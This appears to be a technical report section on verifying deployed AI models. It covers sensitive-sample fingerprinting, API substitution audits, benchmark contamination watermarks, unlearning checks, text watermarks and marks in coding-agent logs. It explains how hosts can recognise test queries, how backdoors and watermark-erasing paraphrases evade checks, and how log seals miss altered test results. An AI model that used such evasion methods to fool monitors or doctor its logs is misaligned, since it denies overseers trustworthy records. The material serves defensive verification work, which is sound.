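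None of these checks prevents a dishonest host from testing the approved file and serving a different one. Gan and Ghodsi come closest to preventing this by hashing the model as it loads into the GPU's memory, but they assume the user is trustworthy.

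## Checking which model a service is running

When a hosting company runs the pneumonia model, the hospital can only send scans and read the answers. If the hospital keeps a copy of the approved model, it can still run a simple test. It records the copy's answers to some scans, sends the same scans to the host, and raises an alarm if any answer differs. The copy can be slow, because the hospital needs it for only a few scans.

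Ordinary images are poor tests of whether a model has changed, because a small change in the weights rarely changes the label of any given image. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three image classifiers in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, and the labels of 0.9%, 0% and 3.2% of ordinary images changed. An ownership trigger set would be no better, because owners want its labels to survive changes to the model. Researchers have therefore looked for images whose labels change more readily.

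### Inputs that react to small changes in the weights

In *VerIDeep*, He and colleagues choose images on which the model's output depends most strongly on its weights. They start from a standard approximation for small changes:

f(W + Δw, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W)ᵀΔw.

Here f(W, x) is the output of a model with weights W for input x, and Δw is the change somebody has made to the weights. The derivative ∂f/∂W measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The hospital doesn't know Δw, but it can choose x to make the derivatives large, so that even a small change to the weights is likely to change the output.

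Suppose somebody lowers one weight by 0.01. On an ordinary scan, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 and the derivative for that weight is 2, so the probability falls to 0.88 and the label stays the same. On a specially chosen scan, the probability is 0.52 and the derivative is 6, so the probability falls to 0.46 and the label changes from "pneumonia" to "clear".

The procedure has four steps:

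1. The customer takes an ordinary image and calculates its sensitivity, which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight under consideration.
2. The customer adjusts the pixels in small steps that raise the sensitivity, and stops before the image looks unusual.
3. After making 100 such images, the customer picks a few that together activate as many of the model's neurons as possible. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, changes to the weights that carry its output onwards won't affect the answer.
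4. The customer records the approved model's answers to the chosen images and later compares them with the host's.

The table shows how often the check detected each change when the service returned only its likeliest label.

| Change to the model | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign model misreads "stop" | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
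| Picture classifier compressed from 32 to 8 bits per weight | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images detected the traffic-sign change only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its three most likely labels instead of one, a single sensitive image was enough to detect every change in the table.

In their summary, He and colleagues report detection rates of over 99% with fewer than ten queries. These rates are averages over 10,000 selections of test images, not 10,000 different attacks, and the deepest model had only 16 layers. They also calculated derivatives only for the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed it. Gao and colleagues object that a verifier can't know in advance which weights an attacker will change.

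VerIDeep makes no assumptions about how the contractor trained the model, so the hospital could use it with any contractor. A pass therefore doesn't verify the training or rule out backdoors already in the approved copy. VerIDeep also doesn't test whether the host runs the model honestly on every request, which He and colleagues leave to other tools, such as protected hardware. The hospital needs a new set of images after each legitimate update.

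### Inputs near a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs on which two labels are tied. Changing the weights tends to move the boundary, which may give an image close to it a different label. This matters most when the service returns only labels, because the hospital can't see a change in probability unless it changes the label.

In *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) train a second network to generate images whose labels change when the classifier is fine-tuned. To check a model, the owner compares the model's labels for these images with a secret key. The method doesn't alter the classifier, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

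A single image changes label only if the boundary moves past it, so Gao and colleagues use pairs of images. They bring an image close to the boundary, then move it across in tiny steps, keeping the last version before the crossing and the first one after it. If the boundary later moves at that point, in either direction, one of the two is likely to change label.

After the researchers planted a backdoor, between 92.6% and 99.6% of the pairs reacted, depending on the dataset. With two earlier methods, 48% to 86% of randomly paired images reacted. On two of the datasets, about three-quarters of the pairs also reacted to fine-tuning so slight that no ordinary image did. Only 45% to 79% of the pairs reacted to compression to 8 bits, and both earlier methods did better on all three datasets.

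The method also adds a small layer, derived from each customer's key, that reduces the model's classes to two. The verifier applies this layer during the check, so the service has to return a score for every class rather than just a label.

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) needs only the labels a model returns, and its users never have to see the weights. It creates test images with an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a compact code and rebuilds the image from it. The method alters the code until the rebuilt image gets a different label, then generates many variations around that point. A trusted server hands out the test images, each for a single use, so that the host can't learn them from earlier checks.

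Wang and colleagues tested classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects and faces. They planted three kinds of backdoor, and separately pruned 15% to 24% of the weights. One test image detected a backdoor about 59% of the time on average, and five detected every change. When all the test images came from a single class, the check needed seven. Randomly chosen ordinary images detected backdoors only 10% to 20% of the time.

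Models that produce images have no labels to compare. Unlike the methods above, *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* alters the model, training it to return a chosen picture, or one with a coloured patch, when it receives a trigger image. The check fails if a later change to the weights spoils that output.

### Allowing for permitted changes

The tests above treat compression as an attack, so a hospital that lets its host compress the model would get an alarm even if the host is honest. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (2021) found that only 0.04% of checks on pruned models passed when using eight sensitive samples, even though pruning can lower accuracy by as little as 0.65%. The paper calls rejecting pruned models unreasonable, because many devices need them, and proposes fingerprints that tolerate pruning.

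Semi-fragile checks are meant for this case. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists two from 2024, one based on adversarial examples. The hospital could also build a simple version itself. As with digests, it can repeat the agreed compression on its own copy, record the compressed copy's answers alongside the original's, and accept a host that matches either list in full.

If the contract allows a range of settings, the hospital can make several compressed copies and keep only the test images on which every copy agrees with the original. But if compression changes the answers to 45% of the images, the hospital loses the images most sensitive to compression, and the rest will probably be less sensitive to a backdoor as well.

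Rounding can also cause false alarms. According to He and colleagues, their method has none, because a model always gives the same answer to the same image. That is true on identical hardware and software, but two types of processor may round the same calculation differently. Gao and colleagues used steps as small as a millionth of the pixel range to place their pairs beside the boundary, where a rounding difference might be enough to change a label. The hospital should first run the approved model on the host's type of processor and discard any image whose answer is unstable.

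### A host that recognises the test

A dishonest host could answer the test images with the approved model and use a cheaper or altered model for everything else. VerIDeep and PublicCheck are designed to prevent this by using test images that look natural. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can still detect such images. The study examined five schemes, including these two, on nine combinations of classifier and dataset. A host that knew which scheme the verifier was using could separate test images from ordinary ones with an average AUC of 0.989 to 1.000.

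They also prove that some of this is unavoidable. Let Δ be the difference between how often test images and ordinary images change label, averaged over a range of alterations to the model. Then some rule can tell the two kinds of image apart with a balanced accuracy of at least

(1 + Δ) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test images and the share of ordinary images that the rule sorts correctly. If Δ is 0.4, balanced accuracy is at least 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. For sensitive samples, Δ was 0.059, which guarantees only 52.9%, yet they were among the easiest to recognise. Most of what makes test images recognisable therefore seems to come from how the schemes make them. Designers may be able to improve that process, but they can't push balanced accuracy below the minimum set by Δ.

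The table shows how recognition affects the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success. MiSentry is a 2024 scheme that looks for inputs on which altered copies of the model disagree with the original. The columns for one changed answer are calculated from the rates that Hoque and colleagues report, assuming independent queries. The last column uses their stricter criterion.

| Test inputs | Answers that change | Queries for one changed answer, host unaware | Queries for one changed answer, host recognises tests | Queries for ten changed answers, host recognises tests |
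|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 22 | about 28,800 | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 9 | about 780 | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13 | about 490 | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 41 | 42 | 221 |

The earlier figures of fewer than ten queries therefore apply only to a host that treats every query alike, and even then they look optimistic. At the rates in the table, ten sensitive samples would detect an alteration 75% of the time, and five PublicCheck images would detect one 82% of the time. The true averages would be lower, because the rates combine six kinds of alteration, some much harder to detect than others.

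Keeping the choice of scheme secret helps the verifier somewhat. In the best case, the host had prepared for MiSentry but the verifier used PublicCheck, which needed 66 queries to get ten changed answers. However, three of the five schemes were each almost as easy for the host to recognise when it had prepared only for the other four.

Hoque and colleagues tried two defences. The first tightens a limit in MiSentry that keeps the model's uncertainty about a test image within the normal range. The host then recognised 72.4% of test images, down from 95.0%, but the share of answers that changed also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. The second defence, a new scheme called MAZE, also keeps the model's internal representation of each test image close to those of ordinary images. The host recognised 60.5% of MAZE's test images, or 76.4% after excluding those that MAZE had failed to modify. But only 7.2%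 of answers changed, so MAZE's test images were hardly more sensitive than ordinary ones.

The hospital might therefore do better to check real requests. It could pick some of the day's scans at random after the host has answered them and run them through its own copy of the model. The host couldn't tell which requests would be checked, because the hospital would choose them only afterwards. By the same calculation as for clean models, if 299 scans all matched, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the host's answers differ from the approved model's.

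This covers the hospital's actual workload, which matters most if the host is saving money with a cheaper model. It would not detect a backdoor that nobody had triggered. The backdoor tests by Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary images are poor at revealing such changes, though this is not apparent from the 7.1% average in the table.

### Randomness and rounding in language models

The hospital can't use the same exact-match comparison for the language model that drafts its radiology reports. The service usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs of the correct model can produce different text.

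Turning off the randomness does not fully solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same two models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. The researchers attribute this to small variations in GPU calculations and to differences between the providers' software. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and everything after that point may change.

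The probabilities carry more information than the text, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But they vary slightly between GPU types and software versions, and the verifier needs a copy of the model to compare them with. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues compared did not return them.

Quantisation was especially hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four older models from those of their quantised copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Exam scores did not help much either. One model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a standard exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

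A statistical test of whole answers did better on large models, but not when the provider mixed the two versions. When 20% of the answers were quantised, the test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

### Audits based on simple choices

Two audits from 2026 use very short answers instead. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each model's choices are skewed in a different way. If the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers, it should do so about 30 times in 50. If the host's model picks 7 only 20 times, the count is almost three standard deviations below what is expected. These audits need no embedded mark, so a customer with access to a trusted source of reference answers can run them without the developer's help.

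In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. They collect 1,000 reference answers to each question from a trusted service and 50 from the service under test. They compare the two sets of answers to each question with a chi-squared test, then combine the five p-values so that one very small value can indicate a mismatch even if the other four are unremarkable.

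They tried this on 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models they studied in more detail, over 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of 250 requests to one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for reference answers that the auditor can reuse.

The 99.5% score is not very sensitive to false alarms because it averages one honest case with 15 substitutions. A test that flagged every provider would still score 93.75%, and a 5% false-alarm rate lowers the score by only 0.3 points. More reassuringly, the average p-value for honest services was about 0.5 to 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from a correctly calibrated test.

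*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that audits a service by asking it for random digits or short strings. IRIS first learns from labelled examples which answers are typical of the advertised model and which of possible substitutes. The auditor then runs a small pilot to estimate how many queries the audit will need, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.

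### Mixed routing

Suppose a provider sends only a share ε of requests to a cheaper model, and a share q of that model's answers are ones that the advertised model would never give. If the provider routes each request independently, the probability of seeing at least one revealing answer in m queries is

1 − (1 − εq)^m.

If the provider sends 10% of queries to a substitute model and half of the substitute's answers reveal it, each query has an εq = 0.05 chance of exposing the substitution. An auditor who sends ten queries has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of catching the provider, and one who sends sixty has about a 95% chance. If the provider halves the share of substituted queries, the auditor needs about twice as many queries for the same chance. The auditor has to send separate queries rather than ask for one long answer, because the provider chooses a model once per query.

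In practice, the advertised model may occasionally give a suspicious answer too. If it does so once in 100 queries, 45% of honest providers would give at least one suspicious answer in a 60-query audit. Requiring three suspicious answers lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.2%, but the audit then catches the dishonest provider only about 69% of the time. For closely related models, whose answers overlap heavily, Zhang and colleagues show that the number of queries needed rises faster as the share of substituted requests falls. Halving that share requires about four times as many queries.

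The test of IRIS used pairs formed from 17 models available through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. Of the 272 pairs, 218 were distinct enough to audit. On those pairs, with 80 queries and 30% of requests going to a substitute, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. If IRIS caught nothing in the other 54 pairs, the average detection rate would be 68%. When the substitute was a model that IRIS had no examples of, detection fell to 78%.

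Both audits can also estimate the share of traffic the provider has diverted to another model. IRIS's estimates were typically within four percentage points when the substitute model was known. In simulations by Miao and colleagues with traffic split equally between the two models, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and less than two with 2,500.

| Audit | Substitution tested | Detection | False-alarm rate |
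|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer test in Cai and colleagues | 20% of answers from a quantised copy | About 5% | 5% (nominal) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30% of answers from another model | 85% on distinguishable pairs | 1.7% (measured) |
| Miao and colleagues | All answers from another model | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models | 5% (nominal) |

### False alarms from honest hosts

Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, daily audits would produce about 18 false accusations a year. Repeating the audit after every alarm would reduce this to about one a year if the errors were independent. Many errors won't be independent, because a lasting but harmless change in the host's software would affect both audits.

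Such changes are common. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that served the same open-weight model and could tell the two services apart in 14 of 15 pairs, because they differed in quantisation and low-level software. The audit correctly found that the services differed, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the difference broke the contract.

Miao and colleagues found that changing the instructions or settings can also make a model fail an audit, even when the model itself is the same. After minor changes, such as a neutral instruction or a shorter limit on answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits. After moderate changes, such as a request for direct answers or a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. After large changes, such as an instruction to prefer the last option, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit. The hospital should therefore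 collect its reference answers with the exact settings in the contract, and ask the host about any recent changes before accusing it of substitution.

These audits check whether a service is running a different model, and passing one is only weak evidence that the right model hasn't been slightly changed. A host could add a backdoor to the language model without affecting how it picks numbers or colours. Hoque and colleagues cite two schemes from 2025 that adapt sensitive queries to language models to detect such changes, but their own experiments cover only image classifiers.

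Requests for random numbers would also stand out among radiology reports. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might recognise audit questions and send them to the advertised model, but leave this problem to future work. If the provider did this, ε in the mixed-routing formula would be zero for every audit query, no matter how many of the hospital's reports came from a cheaper model.

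## Watermarks in evaluation, data deletion, outputs and agent logs

Even if the host runs the approved language model, the hospital has more to check. The contractor may have picked the model for its score on an exam that the developer trained it on. A patient may ask the contractor to remove their records from the model. Other programs handle the model's reports before they reach the patient's file, and an AI agent may have written some of those programs. Researchers have proposed hidden marks for all four problems.

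### Canary strings in exams

Training a model on a test's questions can greatly inflate its score. In *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old language model, answered 16.1% of a set of ten-option questions correctly before training on them and 47.5% after one pass.

The simplest protection is a canary string, a long random identifier included in every file of an exam. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, has one. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and an auditor can ask a finished model to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on text containing the string, because it is too long to guess.

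A model can learn a benchmark's canary string without seeing the benchmark, because people quote well-known canaries in papers and code. It is just as easy to miss a model that did train on the questions, because anyone who copies them to another website may leave the string behind. Ranking the published string against secret decoys, as with training data, gives a sound p-value but solves neither problem, so the mark has to be in the questions themselves.

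### Watermarked exam questions

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put it there by rewording the exam:

1. The exam's author draws a secret key. After every two tokens of text, the key splits the vocabulary afresh into a green half and a red half.
2. A language model rewords each question and favours green tokens as it writes. In one reworded question, 73% of the tokens were green.
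3. After release, an auditor feeds the reworded questions to the suspect model and records its likeliest next token at every point.
4. The auditor counts the green predictions, scoring each combination of context and prediction only once.

A model that never trained on the watermarked benchmark should predict green tokens half the time, and training on it raises that share slightly. In one test, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, which is 13 standard deviations above one half (p < 10⁻³⁸).

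Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens and mixed in three exams up to 16 times. The table shows how many percentage points each score rose, and the p-value of the test.

| Times the exam appeared | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (p = 0.5) | 0 (p = 0.5) | 0 (p = 0.13) |
| 4 | +4.3 (p = 0.001) | +3.1 (p = 0.06) | +5.1 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶) |
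| 8 | +9.5 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶) | +9.9 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵) | +10.2 (p < 10⁻¹²) |
| 16 | +18.2 (p < 10⁻¹²) | +24.9 (p < 10⁻¹²) | +23.5 (p < 10⁻¹²) |

ARC-Challenge is the shortest of the three exams, so it gives the least evidence. The strength of the evidence follows score inflation fairly closely. For example, models of three sizes that each gained about six points on the MMLU questions all had p-values of around 10⁻⁵.

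Sander and colleagues wrongly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. An auditor who tests hundreds of models will find some with low p-values even if all of them are clean.

A weaker watermark can go undetected. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) used a milder preference for green tokens and inserted each question four times into 2 billion tokens of training text. The test by Sander and colleagues did not detect the contamination, giving p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two exams. The paper detected it with its own method, which applies the decoy principle to whole questions by publishing one watermarked rewording of each, keeping others private and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them.

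Rewording questions can also damage a benchmark. Most scores barely changed, and the models kept their ranking on ARC-Easy. But one small model's score on the MMLU questions rose from 38% to 42%, even when the rewording carried no watermark. Some questions, especially in mathematics, stopped making sense, and these errors are hard to spot.

The count requires the model's prediction at every point, and the test loses power if the suspect model splits text into different tokens from the rewording model. Anyone can run the test on a model with public weights. For a closed model, Sander and colleagues suggest that the owner run it, so the result would come from the party under suspicion. They designed the method mainly to detect accidental contamination and acknowledge that a developer could deliberately evade it.

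### Trigger questions with random answers

The method of Cheng and colleagues requires only the model's answers. Before releasing an exam, its author invents several trigger phrases and draws a random answer option for each. The author then adds questions that contain a phrase and lists the drawn option as correct, whether or not it is. To test a model, the author asks it these questions and counts a phrase as a hit if the model's most frequent answer for that phrase is the drawn option.

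With B phrases and K options, a clean model gets each hit with probability 1/K, so

P(at least τ hits) = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = τ to B.

For eight phrases and ten options, the probability of seven or more hits is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.4 million. As with randomly labelled trigger pictures, the formula holds even for a model that answers "A" whenever it is unsure.

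Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on exams in which a tenth of the questions had triggers. On a ten-option exam, four of these models got all eight hits and one got seven, while no clean model got more than one. On a seven-option exam, all five fine-tuned models got eight hits, a result a clean model would get about once in 6 million tests. A single trigger phrase would have been nearly useless, because two of the five clean models matched it by luck on the ten-option exam.

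The method also works for open-ended instructions if the author sorts answers into groups, for example by their opening words. In this setting, one trained model got only four hits from six phrases, and a clean model would do at least that well 0.127% of the time. For all these rates, Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score among the trained models, which they knew only after the test. An author who sets the threshold in advance may miss some trained models or have to accept a higher false-positive rate.

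A flag shows that the model learned from the released exam, but not how much its score rose. A model that isn't flagged may still have learned from the exam, because it may not have learned the triggers, or the developer may have removed their effect. Cheng and colleagues therefore promise a bound on false accusations but not on missed cases. The exam's author also has to leave the trigger questions out of the score, and can't add them to an exam that is already public.

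A hospital can more simply check a model it buys by writing its own test, keeping it secret and running it on the delivered model. Watermarks are more useful for public tests, whose scores the hospital reads in a brochure.

### Checking that data was deleted

When a patient withdraws consent, erasing their records doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The contractor has to retrain the model without those records or use machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of some data without retraining from scratch. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both unlearning and keeping evaluation data intact as unsolved problems.

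Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, let the people who supply the data run the check:

1. A user adds a secret pattern to some of their own records and gives those records a label of the user's choice.
2. After training, the user confirms that the model returns this label when the pattern is present.
3. The user asks the provider to delete the records.
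4. The user sends new inputs with the pattern and counts how often the chosen label comes back.

Suppose the label appears 10% of the time in a model without the records and 70% of the time in a model that still has them. The user sends 30 inputs and complains if the label comes back at least 12 times. A provider that deleted the records would face a false complaint about once in 65,000 tests, and one that kept them would go undetected about once in 6,000. Sommer and colleagues report that both error rates were below one in 1,000 with 30 queries when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data.

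Those rates assume that the provider either removes all the records or leaves the model alone. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) shows that a dishonest provider who does neither can pass pattern-based tests while keeping what the model learned from the user's data. It finds the same weakness in checks that rely on a reproducible record of the unlearning from the provider. Pattern-based tests measure only whether the pattern still works, and a provider can remove the effect of a conspicuous pattern more easily than everything else the model learned from a patient's scans.

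A more serious problem is that the contractor passes a deletion test when the trace is missing, which is only weak evidence that it deleted the data. When the hospital checks that the contractor used its data, by contrast, the trace must be present to pass. A failed deletion test is more informative, although an honest contractor with an imperfect unlearning method could also fail.

A model that reads X-rays also shouldn't be trained on patterns with false labels. The hospital could instead reuse the matched pairs of scans described for training data, where a coin flip decides which scan of each pair the contractor receives. After deletion, the model should have the lower loss on the contractor's scan in about 50 of 100 pairs. But if a faint trace of the data raised the expected count to 60, a test with a false-positive rate of about 4% would miss it 38% of the time. None of these tests would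 detect copies of the data on the provider's disks, or other models trained on it.

### A watermark in generated text

For outputs, the hospital wants to know whether the text in a patient's file is what its model wrote. The usual text watermark uses the same green and red tokens as the reworded exams. As the model writes, the software multiplies the odds that the next token is green by a constant, often written e^δ. With δ = 3, the constant is about 20, which raises a 50% chance of a green token to about 95%. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as when it copies a measurement, the watermark rarely changes the choice, so the token provides little evidence.

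To detect the mark, someone with the key recomputes the colours and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected by chance. For 130 green tokens out of 200 with γ = 0.5, z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. About one in 75,000 texts of this length written without the key would reach that count.

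A high watermark score is evidence that most of the text came from the marked model, but changing "no sign of pneumonia" to "signs of pneumonia" would barely change the score.

### A second mark for edits

Cocktail, the August 2026 scheme by Feng and colleagues, addresses this with the robust and fragile signals described earlier. The robust signal's colours depend on one preceding token, while the fragile signal's colours depend on all the text so far, so an edit scrambles every fragile colour after it. The detector computes a z-score for each signal and labels the text "Tampered" if the robust score is high and the fragile score is low.

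In tests with two small language models, the robust signal identified 99.7% to 100% of unedited texts, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. When 5% or 10% of the tokens were replaced, or another model reversed the sentiment of the text, the fragile signal flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, at a false-alarm rate of 1% on intact ones. Four single-signal watermarks flagged at most 23.1% of them.

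Both signals ignore changes that a reader can't see, such as extra spaces or letters swapped for lookalikes from another alphabet. Without this precaution, swapping in lookalike letters made the fragile signal fail on every text. An older scheme, Bileve, hides a digital signature in the tokens. Its check failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts because converting the delivered text back into tokens did not always reproduce the original ones.

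Cocktail is worst at detecting edits near the end of a text. An edit nine-tenths of the way through destroys only the last tenth of the fragile signal, so a text that scored 9.6 when intact would still score about 8.7 and pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest scoring the last part of the text separately. This gap is serious for a hospital because radiologists usually put their conclusion last.

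### Marks that resist forgery

The z-score also assumes that the text was written independently of the key. A forger may violate this assumption by collecting many marked texts or querying the detector. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. *Soundness* means that text written independently of the keys will not pass. *Unforgeability* means that nobody with limited computing power can produce a passing text that is far from everything they obtained from the marked model, even after studying its outputs and using the detector.

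An ordinary digital signature is unforgeable but breaks if one letter changes. Lin and colleagues build a robust signature, which stays valid for texts close to the signed one:

1. The software computes a special hash of a block of text. Comparing two such hashes reveals whether their texts are close and, if they are, where they differ.
2. The software signs this hash with an ordinary digital signature.
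3. The model writes the next block of text in a way that hides the hash and its signature.
4. A verifier extracts them from each block, checks the signature and tests whether the preceding block is close to the signed one.

The verifier can also recover the original wording of an altered block. This is valuable to a hospital because a block with few changed characters counts as close to the original, even if the change reverses a diagnosis. A doctor can compare the two versions to see what changed.

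These results are theoretical proofs, and they hold only under certain conditions. The model's text must be unpredictable enough to hold a signature, and a short, formulaic report may not be. The guarantee covers only substitutions, so a single inserted word can misalign all the later blocks. The protection against forgery also excludes the last block, which is again where the conclusion of a radiology report would be.

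### Checking a mark without the key

In most schemes the provider keeps the key, because anyone who has it can forge the mark. A hospital that wants to test a report then has to send confidential text to the provider and believe the answer. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, remove both requirements:

1. The provider signs and publishes a record that fixes a public key, the tokenizer and the exact statistical test.
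2. The auditor lists every token in the text with the two tokens before it, and disguises each entry with a random number.
3. The provider applies the secret key to the disguised entries. It returns the results with a proof that it used the key in the published record.
4. The auditor checks the proof, removes the disguise, sees which tokens are green and runs the test.

The provider learns how many entries there were but not what they contained. It can refuse to answer, but it can't give a false result without the auditor detecting it. The auditor can keep a record of the exchange and later show it to a court along with the text, and the court can repeat the calculation without the provider's help.

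At a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000, VOW flagged six of a million unmarked texts, compared with about ten expected. It detected 93.6% of marked texts that were 100 tokens long and 99.4% of those that were 200 tokens long. Other schemes of this type can exceed their nominal rate. An older variant called SelfHash flagged 136 of the same million unmarked texts, almost 14 times the expected number.

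The mark lowers the model's accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the marked model got 78.0% right, compared with 81.1% without the mark. On a programming test, its score fell from 54.9% to 50.0%.

Luan and colleagues state two further conditions for a positive result to link the text to the provider's system. The provider must use the key nowhere else, and the text's author must not have used the detector as a guide while writing. The second condition matters in practice, because Luan and colleagues used the detector's answers to assemble 1,000 texts outside the marked system, and all of them passed. VOW makes such use of the detector harder to police, because the provider can't see the queries and so can't recognise suspicious ones.

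The hospital could check its own reports without a watermark by saving each one as it arrives from the host and comparing against the saved copy later. *SoK*, the survey of marks for generated content, objects that such archives need a lot of storage and coordination, expose private conversations and can't cover openly released models. These objections are serious for an archive of everything a provider generates, but much weaker for a hospital that stores its own reports anyway. A watermark helps with text that arrives from elsewhere without a record.

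### Why no mark survives every rewrite

Rewriting the text weakens all of these marks. After another language model paraphrased the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even at a much looser false-positive rate of 1%. No other scheme in the comparison stayed reliable. Feng and colleagues' robust signal still identified 79% to 92% of texts after paraphrasing by an older program.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is general. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. The proof that strong watermarks are impossible has two main premises:

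- *The attacker can judge quality.* Given a prompt and a candidate answer, the attacker can tell whether the answer is good.
- *The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.* Enough of these changes must also be able to lead from one good answer to practically any other.

Under these premises, an attacker can gradually change the marked answer until it is effectively a random choice among all good answers. A detector with a low false-positive rate must classify most good answers as unmarked, so it will probably classify this one as unmarked too. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. The paper implements the attack against three text watermarks and argues that the premises will become easier to meet as models improve.

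The second premise is easier to dispute. A prompt may have few good answers, or no series of small changes may connect its good answers. But a prompt with few good answers also leaves little room to embed a watermark, so the first possibility does little to help a watermark designer.

Under the theorem, a mark can still be hard to forge, and it can still survive a limited set of changes, which is all that Lin and colleagues promise. The proof does not apply to marks designed to break when the text is changed, so a hospital can still use them to check whether its own reports are unaltered. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to conclude from a missing mark that a person wrote the text.

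### Marks in the logs of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, searching and editing files, running tests and submitting the result. It leaves a log of these actions. If an agent wrote the program that prepares the hospital's scans, the hospital may want to know whose agent it was and whether anyone has changed the log. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) uses a robust mark to identify whose agent it was and a fragile mark to detect changes to the log.

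The robust mark is a six-bit number that identifies the agent's operator. An agent can read a file in several roughly equivalent ways. For some file names, the secret key selects a few of the six bits, and the agent reads the file one way if their sum is even and another if it is odd. Each of these reads gives one equation about the six bits. A verifier with the key collects equations from a batch of logs and looks for the six-bit number that satisfies the most equations.

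The test needs at least ten equations. With exactly ten, all of them must agree with the claimed number, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries. That false-positive rate is tolerable for one dispute but high for screening thousands of batches.

The fragile mark consists of extra actions, called seals, that only read files. After important steps such as an edit or a test run, the software computes a keyed hash of the preceding segment and uses it to choose one of twelve kinds of read action. If somebody alters the segment, the seal still matches it by chance one time in twelve. Another seal covers each pair of segments, which lowers the chance of missing a change to about one in 144. A final seal closes the log.

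Zeng and colleagues tested three agent programs with three language models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator's number recovered from 50 unaltered logs | 27 of 27 batches |
| Recovered after random changes to 20% of actions | 96.3% to 100% |
| Recovered after random changes to 50% of actions | At least 76.5% |
| Recovered after an informed attacker deleted 20% of the marked actions | 23 of 27 batches |
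| Single alteration detected | 95.5% to 100% |
| Single alteration inside a region that the check reported | 95.8% |

The scheme attributes batches of logs well, but it can't attribute every log in a batch individually. It also detects single changes well. Despite the 95.8% figure, it locates a change only to within about a third of the log, since the reported region had a median length of 15 actions and the logs averaged about 41. When an attacker replaced half of the actions in logs from OpenHands, one of the three programs, the reported regions covered only 34% to 49% of the changes.

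The detection figures count only alarms that the unaltered log did not already trigger. A verifier with only one log can't make that comparison, and can't tell a seal that failed for technical reasons from tampering. The hospital would need to know how often unaltered logs trigger an alarm.

The seals also cover only the order and type of the important actions and the files involved, not the full commands or their results, so someone could change the recorded output of a failed test to a success without breaking a seal.

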